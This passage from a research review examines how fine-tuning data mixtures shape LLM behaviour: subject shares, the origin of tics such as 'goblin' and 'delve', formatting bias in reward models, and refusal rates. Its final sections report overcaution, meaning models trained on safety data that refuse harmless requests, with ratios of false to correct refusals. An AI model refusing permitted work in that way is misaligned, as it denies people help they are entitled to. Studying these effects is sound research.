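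| 33B, all subjects mixed | 56.7 | 18.9 | 6.07 |
| 33B, maths and code, then chat | 44.2 | 24.4 | 6.43 |
| 33B, same order, 1/256 of maths and code kept in the chat stage | 56.4 | 25.0 | 6.73 |

With the full data, mixing subjects lowered mathematics scores slightly and code scores more, although the 13B model's code score rose from 17.1 to 19.5. Removing the code and mathematics conversations from ShareGPT, which cut it from 86,000 conversations to 63,000, reduced this interference. Two sources that teach the same subject in different styles may therefore interfere with each other more than two unrelated subjects do. Ending training with chat alone made the models lose much of their mathematical ability, but keeping a tiny amount of mathematics and code in that last stage recovered most of it.

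Dong and colleagues conclude that the amount of data matters more than the ratio between subjects. When they kept all the chat data and added between 1/256 and all of the mathematics and code data, chat quality barely changed. However, their dataset grew as they added data. A developer whose dataset has a fixed size must remove chat examples to add mathematics, so changing the ratio also changes the amount of chat data.

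### Mixing in a newer model

*NebulaExp-8B* (2026), a report by a team at the Chinese company ZTE, made a similar comparison on a much stronger model. The team fine-tuned the pretrained Qwen3 8B on 100,000 mathematics examples, 100,000 code examples, 150,000 examples of other text, or a mix of 44,000 mathematics, 17,000 code and 89,000 other examples. The model trained on the mix scored 44% on the 2024 AIME, against 43% for the mathematics model. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, it scored 23.7%, against 23.4% for the code model, which was trained on almost six times as many code examples. The team chose this mix after trying several on the same benchmarks, so its scores are slightly inflated.

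Other text also helped with reasoning. Models trained only on mathematics or only on code scored 26% and 23% on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, while the model trained on other text scored 64%, though some of that text may resemble the puzzles, according to the report. All four models scored 76% to 79% on IFEval, below the 83% scored by the official version of Qwen3 8B. Adding examples of precise instructions to the mix raised the score to 82%, so the loss came from a gap in the data that was easy to fill.

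The choice of examples within each subject caused a sharper conflict between mathematics and code than the share of data given to each subject. The selection that worked best for mathematics favoured long responses that were hard for the model to predict. It gave 42.5% on AIME and 20.4% on LiveCodeBench, while the best selection for code gave 28.3% and 25.2%. The team attributes the conflict to the model's limited capacity and leaves open whether it also occurs in larger models. In one dataset, removing the 7.1% of examples that failed a correctness check raised the 2025 AIME score by 7 points.

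### Where dilution begins to cost

Zhang and colleagues, whose letter-replacement experiments showed that models needed hundreds of rules to generalize, also tested the effect of variety in ordinary instructions. They fine-tuned two code models on 20,000 examples, replacing some of the coding examples with general requests from Alpaca. The scores are averages over HumanEval, MBPP (another programming test), and stricter versions of both.

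| General examples out of 20,000 | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | CodeQwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.2 | 65.4 |
| 1,000 | 66.2 | 67.2 |
| 2,000 | 67.1 | 68.1 |
| 3,000 | 66.2 | – |
| 4,000 | 66.0 | 66.0 |
| 5,000 | 64.5 | – |

Both models did best with 10% general data. At 25%, DeepSeek-Coder had lost nearly all of the benefit. With its best mix of 20,000 examples, it also beat the 66.4 it scored with 75,000 examples of code alone.

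In the 75,000-example set, the best result (68.4) came from replacing only 2,500 code examples, half with Alpaca and half with step-by-step reasoning. Replacing 15,000 gave 65.9, slightly below code alone. The best number of general examples was therefore similar in both sets, although the larger set was nearly four times the size. A few thousand may be enough to keep a model good at understanding instructions, and adding more may mainly displace code. The exact best number is uncertain because DeepSeek-Coder's gain at 20,000 examples came almost entirely from HumanEval, where it solved about ten more problems, while its MBPP score fell from 75.7 to 75.4.

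To train a general model, Zhang and colleagues started with UltraInteract, a collection of mathematics, code and logic problems, and replaced part of it with the broader OpenOrca collection. They used Mistral 7B and kept the total amount of data the same within each comparison.

| Total examples | Test | No OpenOrca | 10,000 OpenOrca | 20,000 OpenOrca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | IFEval | 25.3 | 43.9 | – |
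| | Other tests | 47.3 | 49.0 | – |
| 40,000 | IFEval | 24.0 | 46.6 | 46.3 |
| | Other tests | 50.3 | 51.6 | 51.0 |
| 60,000 | IFEval | 22.0 | 40.1 | 46.7 |
| | Other tests | 50.4 | 51.9 | 49.8 |
| 80,000 | IFEval | 24.7 | 40.8 | 42.3 |
| | Other tests | 51.6 | 51.9 | 51.2 |

The large gains were on IFEval, where the narrow data left the model very weak. On the other tests, which cover reasoning and knowledge, including 10,000 OpenOrca examples always helped a little, but including 20,000 was slightly worse than including none when the total was 60,000 or 80,000. In the 60,000-example set, OpenOrca therefore began to lower these scores at a share somewhere between 17% and 33%, and the drop was under a point. Doubling UltraInteract from 40,000 to 80,000 examples raised the overall average only from 41.0 to 41.7, while replacing a quarter of the 40,000 with OpenOrca raised it to 47.6.

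### Calculating the shares from small runs

Trying many full-size mixtures is expensive. Li, Liu and Xing (2025), in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, instead predict the loss on each subject from the amounts of data:

$$L_i \approx C_i\left(N_i+k_i\,(N-N_i)^{\alpha_i}\right)^{-\beta_i}+E_i .$$

$N_i$ is the number of training tokens for subject $i$, and $N$ is the total. $E_i$ is the loss that no amount of data would remove, $C_i$ sets the size of the rest, and $\beta_i$ sets how quickly the rest shrinks as data grows. The term with $k_i$ and $\alpha_i$ converts data from other subjects into an equivalent amount of data for subject $i$. If two million tokens of mathematics and conversation teach a model as much about code as 100,000 tokens of code would, the formula adds 100,000 to the count of code tokens.

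The method has three steps:

1. Train a model on equal amounts of each subject. With three subjects, Li and colleagues used 660,000 tokens of each. Then change one subject at a time to a third, half, double and triple that amount, and train again. This takes 13 small runs.
2. For each subject, find the five parameters that best reproduce the five measured losses.
3. For the full budget, find the shares that minimize the sum of the predicted losses.

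The sum is convex, so any local minimum is also the global minimum, and a standard solver can find the best shares. At those shares, moving a token from one subject to another would not reduce the total. If we ignore the transfer term, the published parameters for Llama 3.2 3B give a little over 40% of the data to general instructions, about a third to code and about a quarter to mathematics. Li and colleagues prove that a subject with a higher marginal return than the others never gets a zero share. But a subject that improves slowly can still get little data and remain weak.

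The formula allows data from other subjects only to improve performance, so it can't represent P3 damaging a model's programming ability. The researchers also keep the amount of other data fixed while they vary one subject, so the whole transfer term is a constant in that subject's fit. Five such measurements can't determine $k_i$ and $\alpha_i$ separately, although $\alpha_i$ controls how transfer grows at larger budgets.

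The predicted shares still worked well when Li and colleagues compared them with 21 mixtures of general instructions, mathematics and code, using four models and budgets of 5, 20 and 200 million tokens. With the predicted shares, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was on average only 0.66% higher than with the best of the 21 mixtures.

They then reweighted six subjects in the Tülu 3 data and averaged the scores on six benchmarks.

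| Model | Original shares | Equal tokens | Equal examples | Calculated shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.1 | 49.1 | 47.7 | 50.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61.1 | 63.6 | 60.2 | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64.4 | 67.6 | 68.5 | 68.0 |

The calculated shares scored 0.2 or 0.3 points higher than the best simple alternative on the Llama models and 0.5 points lower on Qwen. Even the 2.7-point gain over the original shares on the 70B model is doubtful. HumanEval rose from 44.5 to 68.3 although the share of code fell from 13% to 10%, and without that benchmark the original shares would score higher, at 64.4 against 62.9. IFEval fell from 65.3 to 51.2 although the share of precise instructions rose from 2% to 16%. Li and colleagues suspect overfitting, because they had to repeat a small set of examples many times to reach that share.

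*DomainPilot* (2026) also uses loss curves to set each subject's share of the data. It cut chat by 8% because the loss on chat levelled off fastest, and raised software engineering by 15% and terminal use by 25%. The benchmarks for the two raised subjects improved by 3.8% and 3.6%, and general knowledge improved slightly despite the cut to chat.

### How Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 chose their shares

The Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the data behind its models, used experiments and judgement to decide how much of each kind of data to include. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), the developers first identified the skills in which a model trained on their previous data lagged behind the best models. For each skill, they tried different mixes and kept the one that produced the highest score, ignoring other skills, to estimate how good the model could get. They then combined these mixes, added or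 removed datasets to improve lagging skills, and cut down very large datasets.

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a more systematic test. The developers started with a base mix of 100,000 examples and added up to 100,000 from one category at a time. These are some of the results for Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers without a long chain of thought:

| Added category | Maths (GSM8K) | Code (HumanEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval) | IFEval |
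|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1 | 23.2 | 5.8 | 61.7 |
| Mathematics | 39.7 | 18.3 | 5.4 | 54.0 |
| Code | 28.2 | 26.8 | 5.8 | 57.3 |
| Precise instructions | 42.2 | 14.6 | 5.5 | 74.1 |
| Conversations from WildChat | 32.2 | 23.2 | 19.2 | 59.7 |
| Other languages | 31.4 | 21.3 | 4.9 | 60.3 |

Most categories of data raised scores in their own subject and lowered them in others. Precise instructions raised GSM8K scores more than mathematics data did, perhaps because they taught the model to give answers in the expected form. On MATH, a harder test, mathematics data helped far more. Data in other languages lowered scores only slightly, but these benchmarks are in English and don't measure what the data added in those languages.

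The developers included at least part of every category they tested, since nearly all of them helped somewhere. The final shares of prompts were as follows:

| Subject | Tülu 3 | Olmo 3 Think 7B | Olmo 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 36% | 38% | 13% |
| Code | 15% | 30% | 15% |
| General chat | 12% | 4% | 14% |
| Precise instructions | 3% | 16% | 6% |
| Safety | 12% | 4% | 5% |
| Other languages | 11% | 4% | 5% |
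| Science, puzzles, tool use and other | 11% | 5% | 42% |

Counting prompts understates how much mathematics Tülu 3 contains. Li and colleagues used a version that left out non-English and very long examples, and mathematics made up 58% of its tokens. Olmo 3 Instruct could use a smaller share of mathematics because its training started from the Think model, which had already been trained on more than 850,000 mathematics examples.

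Removing a subject from Tülu 3's SFT data mostly lowered the model's scores on that subject. Without the mathematics data, the 8B model's GSM8K score fell from 76.2 to 64.1, while HumanEval barely changed and IFEval fell by 2 points. Without the safety data, the safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7 and most other scores stayed about the same. Removing WildChat, by contrast, lowered most scores slightly. The mix of subjects that works for SFT may not suit later stages of training. In Olmo 3's preference tuning, adding more code prompts made the model worse at code.

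### Whether there is a best mix

In Li and colleagues' formula, the best mix depends on the model, the budget, the list of subjects and the measure of success. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026), which studies pretraining, predicts that the best mix is 50% mathematics and 40% code for HumanEval, and 50% mathematics and 40% encyclopedia text for GSM8K. Models trained on the predicted best mixes did better than those trained on the predicted worst, which were half books. This confirms the direction of the predictions, but beating the predicted worst mix is a much easier test than finding the best one.

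The effect of the mix also depends on the base model. In Li and colleagues' comparison, equal numbers of examples gave the worst average for both Llama models and the best for Qwen. After fine-tuning on the full Tülu 3 mix, Llama 3.1 8B scored 31.5 on MATH and Qwen2.5 7B scored 49.4. That 18-point gap is more than twice the drop in the Llama model's score when the developers removed all the mathematics data. A model that learned a lot of mathematics in pretraining may need a smaller share in fine-tuning, although this comparison didn't vary the share for Qwen.

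Random variation also makes it hard to identify the best mix. Three training runs of the 70B Tülu 3 model on the same data, differing only in random seed, had average scores from 70.0 to 72.6. That range is about as large as the gain from reweighting the data for Llama 3.1 70B. Benchmarks can reliably reveal that a subject is missing, but they are often too noisy to determine whether a subject should make up 12% or 16% of the data.

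The result also depends on how developers divide the data into subjects. When Li and colleagues reweighted Orca, they used its four source collections as the categories. Each source contained many kinds of task, and the calculated shares did not consistently improve benchmark scores. Even with sensible subjects, the result depends on how finely developers split them. The method gives each of Tülu 3's six subjects a sixth of the objective. If a developer split mathematics into algebra and geometry, the two together would count for two sevenths, and the calculation could give mathematics a larger share of the data even though nobody had decided it was more important.

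## Overused words and formats traced to training data

Training data also affect how a model writes. A habit such as a favourite word, or a bulleted list in every answer, can come from a skew in the prompts, in the responses the model learns to imitate, or in the ratings that steer it towards some responses. Researchers have closely studied ChatGPT's mentions of goblins, the overuse of words such as "delve", and the heavy use of lists and bold text. In all three cases, the evidence points mainly to the ratings, but it is much stronger for formatting than for "delve".

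### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked the model's answers for verbal tics. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company was not very concerned until GPT-5.4, when the increase was larger and OpenAI could identify the source of most of the creature references.

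ChatGPT's users could choose a personality, which added a system prompt (a set of standing instructions) to their conversations. The "Nerdy" prompt asked for playful language, but the parts OpenAI published don't mention creatures. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions, so its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as ChatGPT's other responses. OpenAI does not say what share of training used the Nerdy prompt, which may differ from its 2.5% share of responses.

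To find the cause, OpenAI took responses the model had written during reinforcement learning and compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the responses with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited, but this figure doesn't show how much higher. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets. The smallest number that yields 76.2% is 21, with 16 favouring the creature words. If each of 21 datasets were equally likely to go either way, 16 or more would favour those words only about 1% of the time.

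The habit therefore started with a reward signal, which is a skew in the ratings. An uneven set of prompts can't explain it, because the audit compared responses to the same task. OpenAI describes a loop with five steps:

1. The reward gave high scores to playful responses.
2. Some of the high-scoring responses contained creature words.
3. The model began to use those words more often in its rollouts, the responses it writes during reinforcement learning.
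4. OpenAI used rollouts as examples for SFT.
5. Training on these examples made the model still more likely to mention creatures.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without it. In a hypothetical example, mentions might rise from 1 in 100 responses to 5 in 100 with the prompt, and from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000 without it. Most goblin mentions would still appear under the Nerdy prompt, even though the habit had spread to responses without it. Habits can spread this way when different prompts share parameters.

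The evidence for the last two steps is less direct. OpenAI found many examples mentioning goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's SFT data, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. The loop would produce this increase, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may also have affected it directly. OpenAI reports no training run that removes only the reward or only the SFT examples, which would separate the two effects.

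*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides limited evidence from a controlled experiment in which small open models were taught to mention goblins through SFT. When every training example included a persona prompt, the models mentioned goblins in 63.8% of answers under that prompt and only 0.4% under others. In a second version, the researchers taught the habit without any system prompt before repeating the persona training, and mentions under other prompts reached 68.0%. The rate was 46.4% after the first stage, so the persona training added about 22 points outside the persona.

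This suggests that a goblin habit learned only under Nerdy might have stayed there, and that reusing outputs as general training data could have helped it spread. But reinforcement learning may spread habits differently from supervised fine-tuning, and these models had only 4 or 8 billion parameters.

### What OpenAI did about the goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking then dropped. This removed the prompt that most often triggered these mentions, but the habit remained. OpenAI also removed the reward signal, which addresses the first two steps of the loop, and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data, which addresses the fourth. Such a filter needs to account for context, because OpenAI found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate, and filtering on words alone would also delete answers about real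 pigeons.

These changes came too late for GPT-5.5. OpenAI instructed Codex, its coding agent, not to mention the creatures. Gizmodo found the instruction in a document the company had posted online (*‘Never Talk About Goblins’*). An instruction can suppress a trained habit without removing it. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained a model to accept harmful requests, then told it in the system prompt to refuse them. It still accepted 26.2%, compared with none before the training.

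They also tested a way to prevent a habit from spreading to other prompts. After training on goblin examples with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 39.4% of answers under other prompts. When the researchers mixed in ordinary responses that the original model had written without a system prompt, that figure fell to 4.0%. The model still mentioned goblins as often as before under the training prompt.

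### Where "delve" came from

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, compared abstracts from 2020 and 2024 in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and picked 50 words whose use had risen sharply for no obvious reason (unlike "omicron"). The sharpest rise was for "delves", from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words. They then had ChatGPT-3.5 write its own versions of about 10,000 abstracts from 2020. ChatGPT used 21 of the 50 words significantly more often than the human authors had.

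The 21 words were far rarer in Wikipedia, news text and preprint abstracts than in ChatGPT's writing, so the model was probably not just copying word frequencies from its pretraining text. To test the role of architecture, the researchers compared the pretrained and chat versions of Llama 2, which have the same architecture. The pretrained version was slightly less certain about the next word in ChatGPT's abstracts than in human ones, with an entropy per word of 1.633 against 1.616. The chat version was much more certain about the next word in ChatGPT's abstracts, at 0.886 against 1.051.

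This points to a stage after pretraining but doesn't show which one, because the chat version had been through both SFT and preference tuning. The difference may also reflect features of ChatGPT's style other than these words.

To test the ratings directly, Juzek and Ward asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the overused words. The results were inconclusive, possibly in part because ChatGPT had to include words that didn't always suit the content. Participants disliked abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence but showed no clear preference otherwise.

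### A second experiment on raters

In a follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) gave two versions of Llama 3.2 3B the first halves of 9,853 abstracts to continue. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the pretrained version's text and 51.4 times per million in that of the Instruct version, which has had SFT and preference tuning. The Instruct version used 814 words significantly more than the pretrained version did, and it used 813 of those more than the human authors had.

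The researchers then tested whether people prefer text that contains more of these words:

1. The Instruct model wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts.
2. The researchers discarded versions outside a narrow range of lengths, and those with words already notorious as signs of AI writing, such as "delve" and "realm".
3. They scored the rest by adding up the overused words, giving more weight to those that the Instruct model overused most.
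4. For each abstract they paired the highest-scoring version with the lowest, and kept 30 pairs with large differences in score and similar lengths.
5. They recruited 400 people, 90% of them from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, to say which version in each pair they preferred.

After the researchers removed careless participants, 213 people and 4,039 ratings remained. Participants chose the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time. This result is highly significant in a chi-square test, but the test treats every rating as independent, even though each person rated up to 20 pairs and each pair had about 135 ratings.

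The paper also fits a regression that allows for differences between people and between pairs, and reports an average preference of 0.524 with a $z$ of 33.2. That $z$ tests whether the preference differs from zero, which is not the question. It implies a standard error of about 0.016, and against the relevant value of 0.5 it gives

$$z=\frac{0.524-0.5}{0.016}\approx1.5,$$

or a $p$-value of about 0.13. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that raters prefer these words.

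The word "nuanced" also went against the trend. Participants chose the high-scoring version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. People may have learned to recognise the word as a sign of AI writing, as they apparently had with "delve". If so, raters today could be pushing models away from words that earlier raters encouraged.

### What is still unknown about the raters

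AI companies publish little about the people who rate responses. Juzek and Ward recruited participants in Africa and Southeast Asia because companies often hire raters in poorer countries. But they had no comparison group from elsewhere, so they couldn't tell whether such raters like these words more than other people do. The raters' youth is another possible explanation, since most of the words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. Working conditions might also matter, because someone skimming an unfamiliar text may take an impressive word as a sign of quality.

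A popular theory is that "delve" is more common in the English of countries such as Nigeria, where some raters live. Juzek and Ward found no support for this in a collection of regional varieties of English, but the collection has only about a million words for most varieties. "Delve" appeared 0.58 times per million words in PubMed in 2020, and at that rate a sample of this size would often contain none. With so little text, a researcher could easily miss a variety of English in which people use the word twice as often.

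The skew that led to the overuse of "delve" was therefore probably in the ratings, but it may also have been in the SFT responses. Juzek and Ward doubt that instruction tuning contributes to the overuse, but comparing a pretrained model with a fully trained one can't rule it out. In OpenAI's case, references to goblins also appeared in the SFT data.

The overuse has continued in newer models and extends beyond English. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) describes a later comparison by Juzek, in which GPT-4.1 overused a verb meaning something like "emphasize" in 24 of 34 languages. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) argues that preference tuning probably also explains the overuse of "not X but Y" phrases. The argument is by analogy with "delve", so it is no stronger than the evidence that preference tuning explains the overuse of that word.

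### A few hundred ratings that favour lists or bold text

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of formatting directly. They started with UltraFeedback, a set of responses scored by GPT-4, and removed every pair of responses that contained bold text or a list. They then added a small number of pairs that differed only in formatting, with the formatted response labelled as better. They trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B on each mix and tested it on 200 other pairs that differed only in formatting. A model that ignored formatting would choose the formatted version about 50% of the time.

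| Biased pairs added | Bold version preferred | List version preferred |
|---|---|---|
| none | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

The dataset had 71,600 pairs before the removal, so 0.14% is at most about 100 pairs. That was enough to raise the preference for lists by 20 points. Only the biased pairs differed between runs, so this is strong evidence that skewed ratings can cause a reward model's bias.

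The percentages make the effect look more surprising than it is. The researchers had first removed all formatted responses, so the added pairs were less than 1% of the data but all of the evidence about formatting. In an ordinary dataset, some raters prefer the plain response, and it would presumably take more biased pairs to outweigh them. The effect probably depends on the share of biased pairs among pairs where only one response has the format.

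Zhang and colleagues added biased pairs only for bold text and lists. For emojis, they tested existing preference models, which disagreed widely. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with emojis 87% of the time, but one open reward model did so only 15% of the time. Chatbot Arena voters favoured bold text and lists but not emojis.

### How further training amplifies a small preference

Zhang and colleagues then used these reward models to train assistants. In one test, Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote five responses to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best and the worst. The researchers trained the assistant on those pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response more likely and the other less likely. The assistant already used bold text and lists often, and it used them more after training. This happened even with the reward model trained on no formatted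 responses, perhaps because lists tend to appear alongside other features it scored highly, such as length.

Picking the best of five responses can quickly magnify a preference. Suppose an assistant uses a list in 30% of its responses, and the reward model always scores responses with lists higher than those without. At least one of the five responses will contain a list for $1-0.7^5\approx83\%$ of prompts, so 83% of the chosen responses will have lists.

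In online training, the updated assistant generates new responses for the next round, so that round starts from a higher rate. In experiments, this amplified the bias more than training on one fixed batch. After one round with 20,000 prompts, the assistant was about as biased as one trained on a fixed batch with 60,000, and later rounds increased the bias further. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that also uses fresh responses, had a similar effect.

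The standard objective for this kind of training shows how even a tiny preference can grow. It rewards high scores but penalizes the assistant for moving away from its starting version, $\pi_0$. The best possible assistant under this objective gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\eta},$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\eta$ is the strength of the penalty. If raters choose one version of a text with probability $p$, a reward model that fits them exactly scores it higher by $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Training then multiplies the odds of that version by $\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\eta}$.

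If we take the 52.4% preference from the second "delve" experiment at face value, the odds of the version with more overused words rise 2.6-fold at the optimum with $\eta=0.1$, the value in the DPO runs, and 6.8-fold with $\eta=0.05$. Real training may stop well short of this optimum, but the calculation shows that a preference too small for raters to notice in themselves could still produce an obvious habit in the model.

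### Why deleting formatted responses was a poor remedy

To fix this, Zhang and colleagues tried deleting every pair in which a response contained the unwanted format, which removed 57% of the original UltraFeedback pairs. They also tried training the reward model to give two scores, one for quality and one for the effect of formatting, so that the formatting score could be ignored later. The last four columns show accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, excluding pairs where formatting might affect the result.

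| Method | Bold preferred | Lists preferred | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Formatted pairs deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
| Separate formatting score | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |

Deletion removed the bias here, but accuracy fell by 4 to 8 points. The separate score removed the bias with almost no loss of accuracy. The researchers blame the smaller dataset for the drop, but the formatted pairs may also have covered different kinds of request. Deleting a random 57% of pairs would have tested their explanation. They also argue that deletion leaves some bias behind, since their first reward model trained without formatted responses still preferred bold text 57.5% of the time. With only 200 test pairs, that is barely distinguishable from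 50%.

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reuses this setup and also reports that deletion makes the reward model worse. Its figures for the uncorrected model are the same, 89.0% and 92.5%, so it may not be an independent replication.

Newer reward models still have biases of this kind. *BiasReducer* (2026) lists length, formatting and emojis among the biases it tries to reduce, and *SteerRM* (2026) finds that different reward models represent formatting in similar ways in their early layers. According to *One Bias After Another* (2026), reward models can also favour or penalize the style of particular language model families. This bias accounts for about 1% of the variation in their rankings on average, and 4% to 16% for individual models.

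However, a preference for lists is not always a mistake. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote responses to add structure such as lists without changing the content, and found that preference models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time. In a sample of the training data for the four reward models they studied, structured responses had won 65.5% of comparisons with unstructured ones. But people who saw the rewritten pairs chose the structured version about as often as the reward models did, so the gap between the two figures doesn't by itself show that the models amplified a bias in the ratings. The reward models' choices differed from people's much more on vague answers and unnecessary jargon.

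The researchers then fine-tuned the reward models on extra pairs in which the worse response had the suspect feature. The models' disagreement with people fell by 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon. For structure, it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the original models had matched people's preference and the extra pairs moved them away from it.

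## Refusals, yes-answers and opinions that follow the mix of examples

The mix of examples can also change which requests a model refuses, whether it affirms false statements, and which side it takes on political questions. The evidence is strongest for refusals, because researchers have trained the same models on different amounts of safety data. It is much weaker for political opinions, where the main study compares existing datasets with existing models.

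### A few percent of safety data

Alpaca and similar collections contain few harmful requests, so a model trained on them mostly learns to comply. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, trained LLaMA 7B on Alpaca alone and found that 44 of its first 50 responses to malicious instructions were unsafe.

They then took 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers. GPT-3.5 turned the questions into instructions and wrote safe responses, most of them refusals. The researchers added between 100 and 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 from Alpaca, so safety data made up between 0.5% and 9% of the total. Responses became less harmful with as few as 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 (2.4% to 4.8%) were enough for a substantial reduction. (*Discern Truth from Falsehood* cites this study for the claim that about 5% of refusals brings safe responses to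 about 95% of toxic prompts, but that result does not appear in the paper's text.)

Larger amounts of safety data made the model refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" With 2,000 safety examples, more than half of its responses to 50 such prompts from an early version of XSTest showed exaggerated caution. The problem did not show up in a test of general helpfulness, where the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model was 30% without safety data and 33% with 2,000 examples.

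Safety examples are only 9% of the training data, but they probably make up a much larger share of the alarming prompts, which could explain why they cause so many false refusals. Suppose that 20 of the 20,000 Alpaca prompts use a word like "kill" harmlessly, and that 5% of the safety prompts use it to ask for something harmful. With 100 safety examples, the data contains 5 refusals and 20 helpful answers to prompts with that word, so 20% are refusals. With 2,000 safety examples, it contains 100 refusals, and the share rises to 83%. Bianchi and colleagues also suspect that their data had too few harmless prompts of this kind.

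The form of the safety prompts also mattered. A model trained on the original questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with harmful instructions more often than one trained on instructions covering the same subjects ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house").

### Refusals spread beyond their subject

Safety data on a single subject can make a model refuse prompts on other subjects, including harmless ones. According to *Safety for Whom?* (2026), training Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful political prompts raised its refusal rate on such prompts from 9% to 85%. The model's rate of unsafe responses on a broader set of harmful prompts fell from 26% to 0.1%, but it also refused 74% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, up from 2%.

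When the training data contains no helpful examples, models quickly learn to refuse even harmless prompts. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, trained five models that can handle Arabic on refusals only. Three were refusing more than 80% of harmless prompts by step 10, and the other two by step 30.

The researchers then mixed in helpful examples in various ratios. For each model, they picked the run that refused the fewest harmless prompts while still refusing at least 90% of harmful ones. The test set was AraSafe, with 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful prompts written by people.

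| Model | Helpful examples : refusals | Harmless prompts refused, before → after | Harmful prompts refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 95:5 | 19.4% → 16.5% | 86.2% → 92.3% |
| Fanar 9B | 80:20 | 28.8% → 14.0% | 74.7% → 90.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95:5 | 10.6% → 22.0% | 79.6% → 92.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 95:5 | 9.5% → 22.6% | 71.1% → 92.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95:5 | 8.3% → 18.6% | 69.9% → 92.4% |

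ALLaM and Fanar improved on both measures, while the other three refused about twice as many harmless prompts as before, even though only 5% of their training examples were refusals. Qwen2.5 7B refused about 280 more harmful prompts and 1,100 more harmless ones, or about four false refusals for every correct one gained. This ratio would be worse in ordinary use if harmful requests are rarer there than in AraSafe, where they make up a tenth of the prompts.

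A 95:5 mix was sufficient for four models but too weak for Fanar, which refused only 79% of harmful prompts. The researchers tested only three ratios for some models and didn't equalize the amount of training, and they don't claim that the ratio caused the differences. The length of training also mattered. With 30% refusals, ALLaM refused 40% of harmless prompts at one checkpoint and 20% at a later one, while still refusing more than 92% of harmful ones.

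All the harmful training prompts were in Modern Standard Arabic. On Arabizi, which is Arabic written in Latin letters, the selected models refused more harmful prompts than before, but none refused as many as 90%, and three refused fewer than 55%. So a model can be overcautious in the form of a language that its safety data cover and still be too permissive in a form the data leave out.

More safety data doesn't always make a model safer. *DataRx* (2026) mixed safety examples into fine-tuning on school mathematics. Better safety usually came with more false refusals, but the results depended heavily on the source of the examples. Safety got worse as the share of examples from the BeaverTails dataset grew, possibly because many were noisy. A small number of examples from another dataset, Aegis, greatly reduced the success rate of attacks, but adding more sometimes raised it again. *DataRx*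 suggests that the larger Aegis sets made the model overfit to the few kinds of risk they covered.

### Harmless look-alikes

If false refusals come from a lack of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, adding such prompts should help more than adding general data. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. They had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training prompt to remove the harm and keep everything else. For example, a request for steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to open the cabinet and retrieve documents legally.

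The starting model was a version of Llama 3 8B that rarely refused anything. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of these look-alikes and 96% of much looser rewordings that had dropped details such as the cabinet. When helpful examples carried 80% of the weight in the loss, it still refused 71% of the look-alikes and 45% of the loose rewordings.

The main comparison combined the refusals with either about 22,000 Alpaca examples or just 248 look-alikes with helpful answers.

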